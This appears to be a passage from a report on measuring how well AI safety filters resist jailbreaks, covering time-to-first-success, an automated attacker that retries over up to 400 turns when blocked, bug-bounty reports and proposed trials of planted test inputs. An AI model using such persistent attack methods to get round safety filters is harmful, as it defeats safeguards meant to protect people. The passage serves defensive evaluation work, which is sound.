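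The time attackers take to first succeed is more informative, and Anthropic uses it as a standard. The company expects its cybersecurity filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't expect it to be unbreakable. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 at the critical level, the highest on its severity scale.

Automated attackers could make such tests routine. Anthropic built one that gets up to 400 turns to complete a short cyberattack task and can go back or start again when the filter blocks it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. Models of this level could usually do the tasks without safeguards, so the failures mostly reflect the safeguards. But Anthropic had trained the filter on attacks from its automated attackers, so an attacker with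 different methods would probably succeed more than 5% of the time.

Red-teaming and planted tests work best together. When a tester reports a new jailbreak, for example through Anthropic's bug-bounty programme on HackerOne, the developer can write new requests that use it and plant them before retraining the filter. The gap between the filter's hit rates on these and on older inputs of similar difficulty shows roughly how much the library of test inputs overstates the filter's performance. This estimate may be too low, because it leaves out attacks that nobody has reported.

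### Testing whether planted inputs reduce misses

TSPA's guide presents reverse quality sampling as a way to measure mistakes but cites no trial of whether it prevents them. A developer could run such a trial with the people who review a filter's flags. The developer would randomly split the reviewers into two groups and plant extra harmful requests, with feedback, in only one group's queue. Both groups would also get a few confirmed harmful requests from the past, without feedback, and the same number of harmless controls. The main outcome would be the difference between the groups in how many of the past harmful requests they missed.

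Each group would need about 360 of the past requests, or more if reviewers differ widely in skill, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 30%. At 25 a day for each group, this would take about two weeks. The controls would show whether the reviewers had become better at identifying harmful requests or only more inclined to call requests harmful. A third group that got the extra requests without feedback would show whether the requests or the feedback had made the difference.

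Testing whether feedback improves the filter itself wouldn't require reviewers. The developer would train two copies of the filter, one with extra examples modelled on the planted requests the filter had missed and the other with the same number of ordinary synthetic examples. It would set both to the same false-alarm rate on live traffic, without letting either block anyone, then compare them on attacks by testers whose work was in neither copy's training data. If the first copy caught more attacks, but only of the kinds the planted requests had covered, the feedback would have a narrow benefit.
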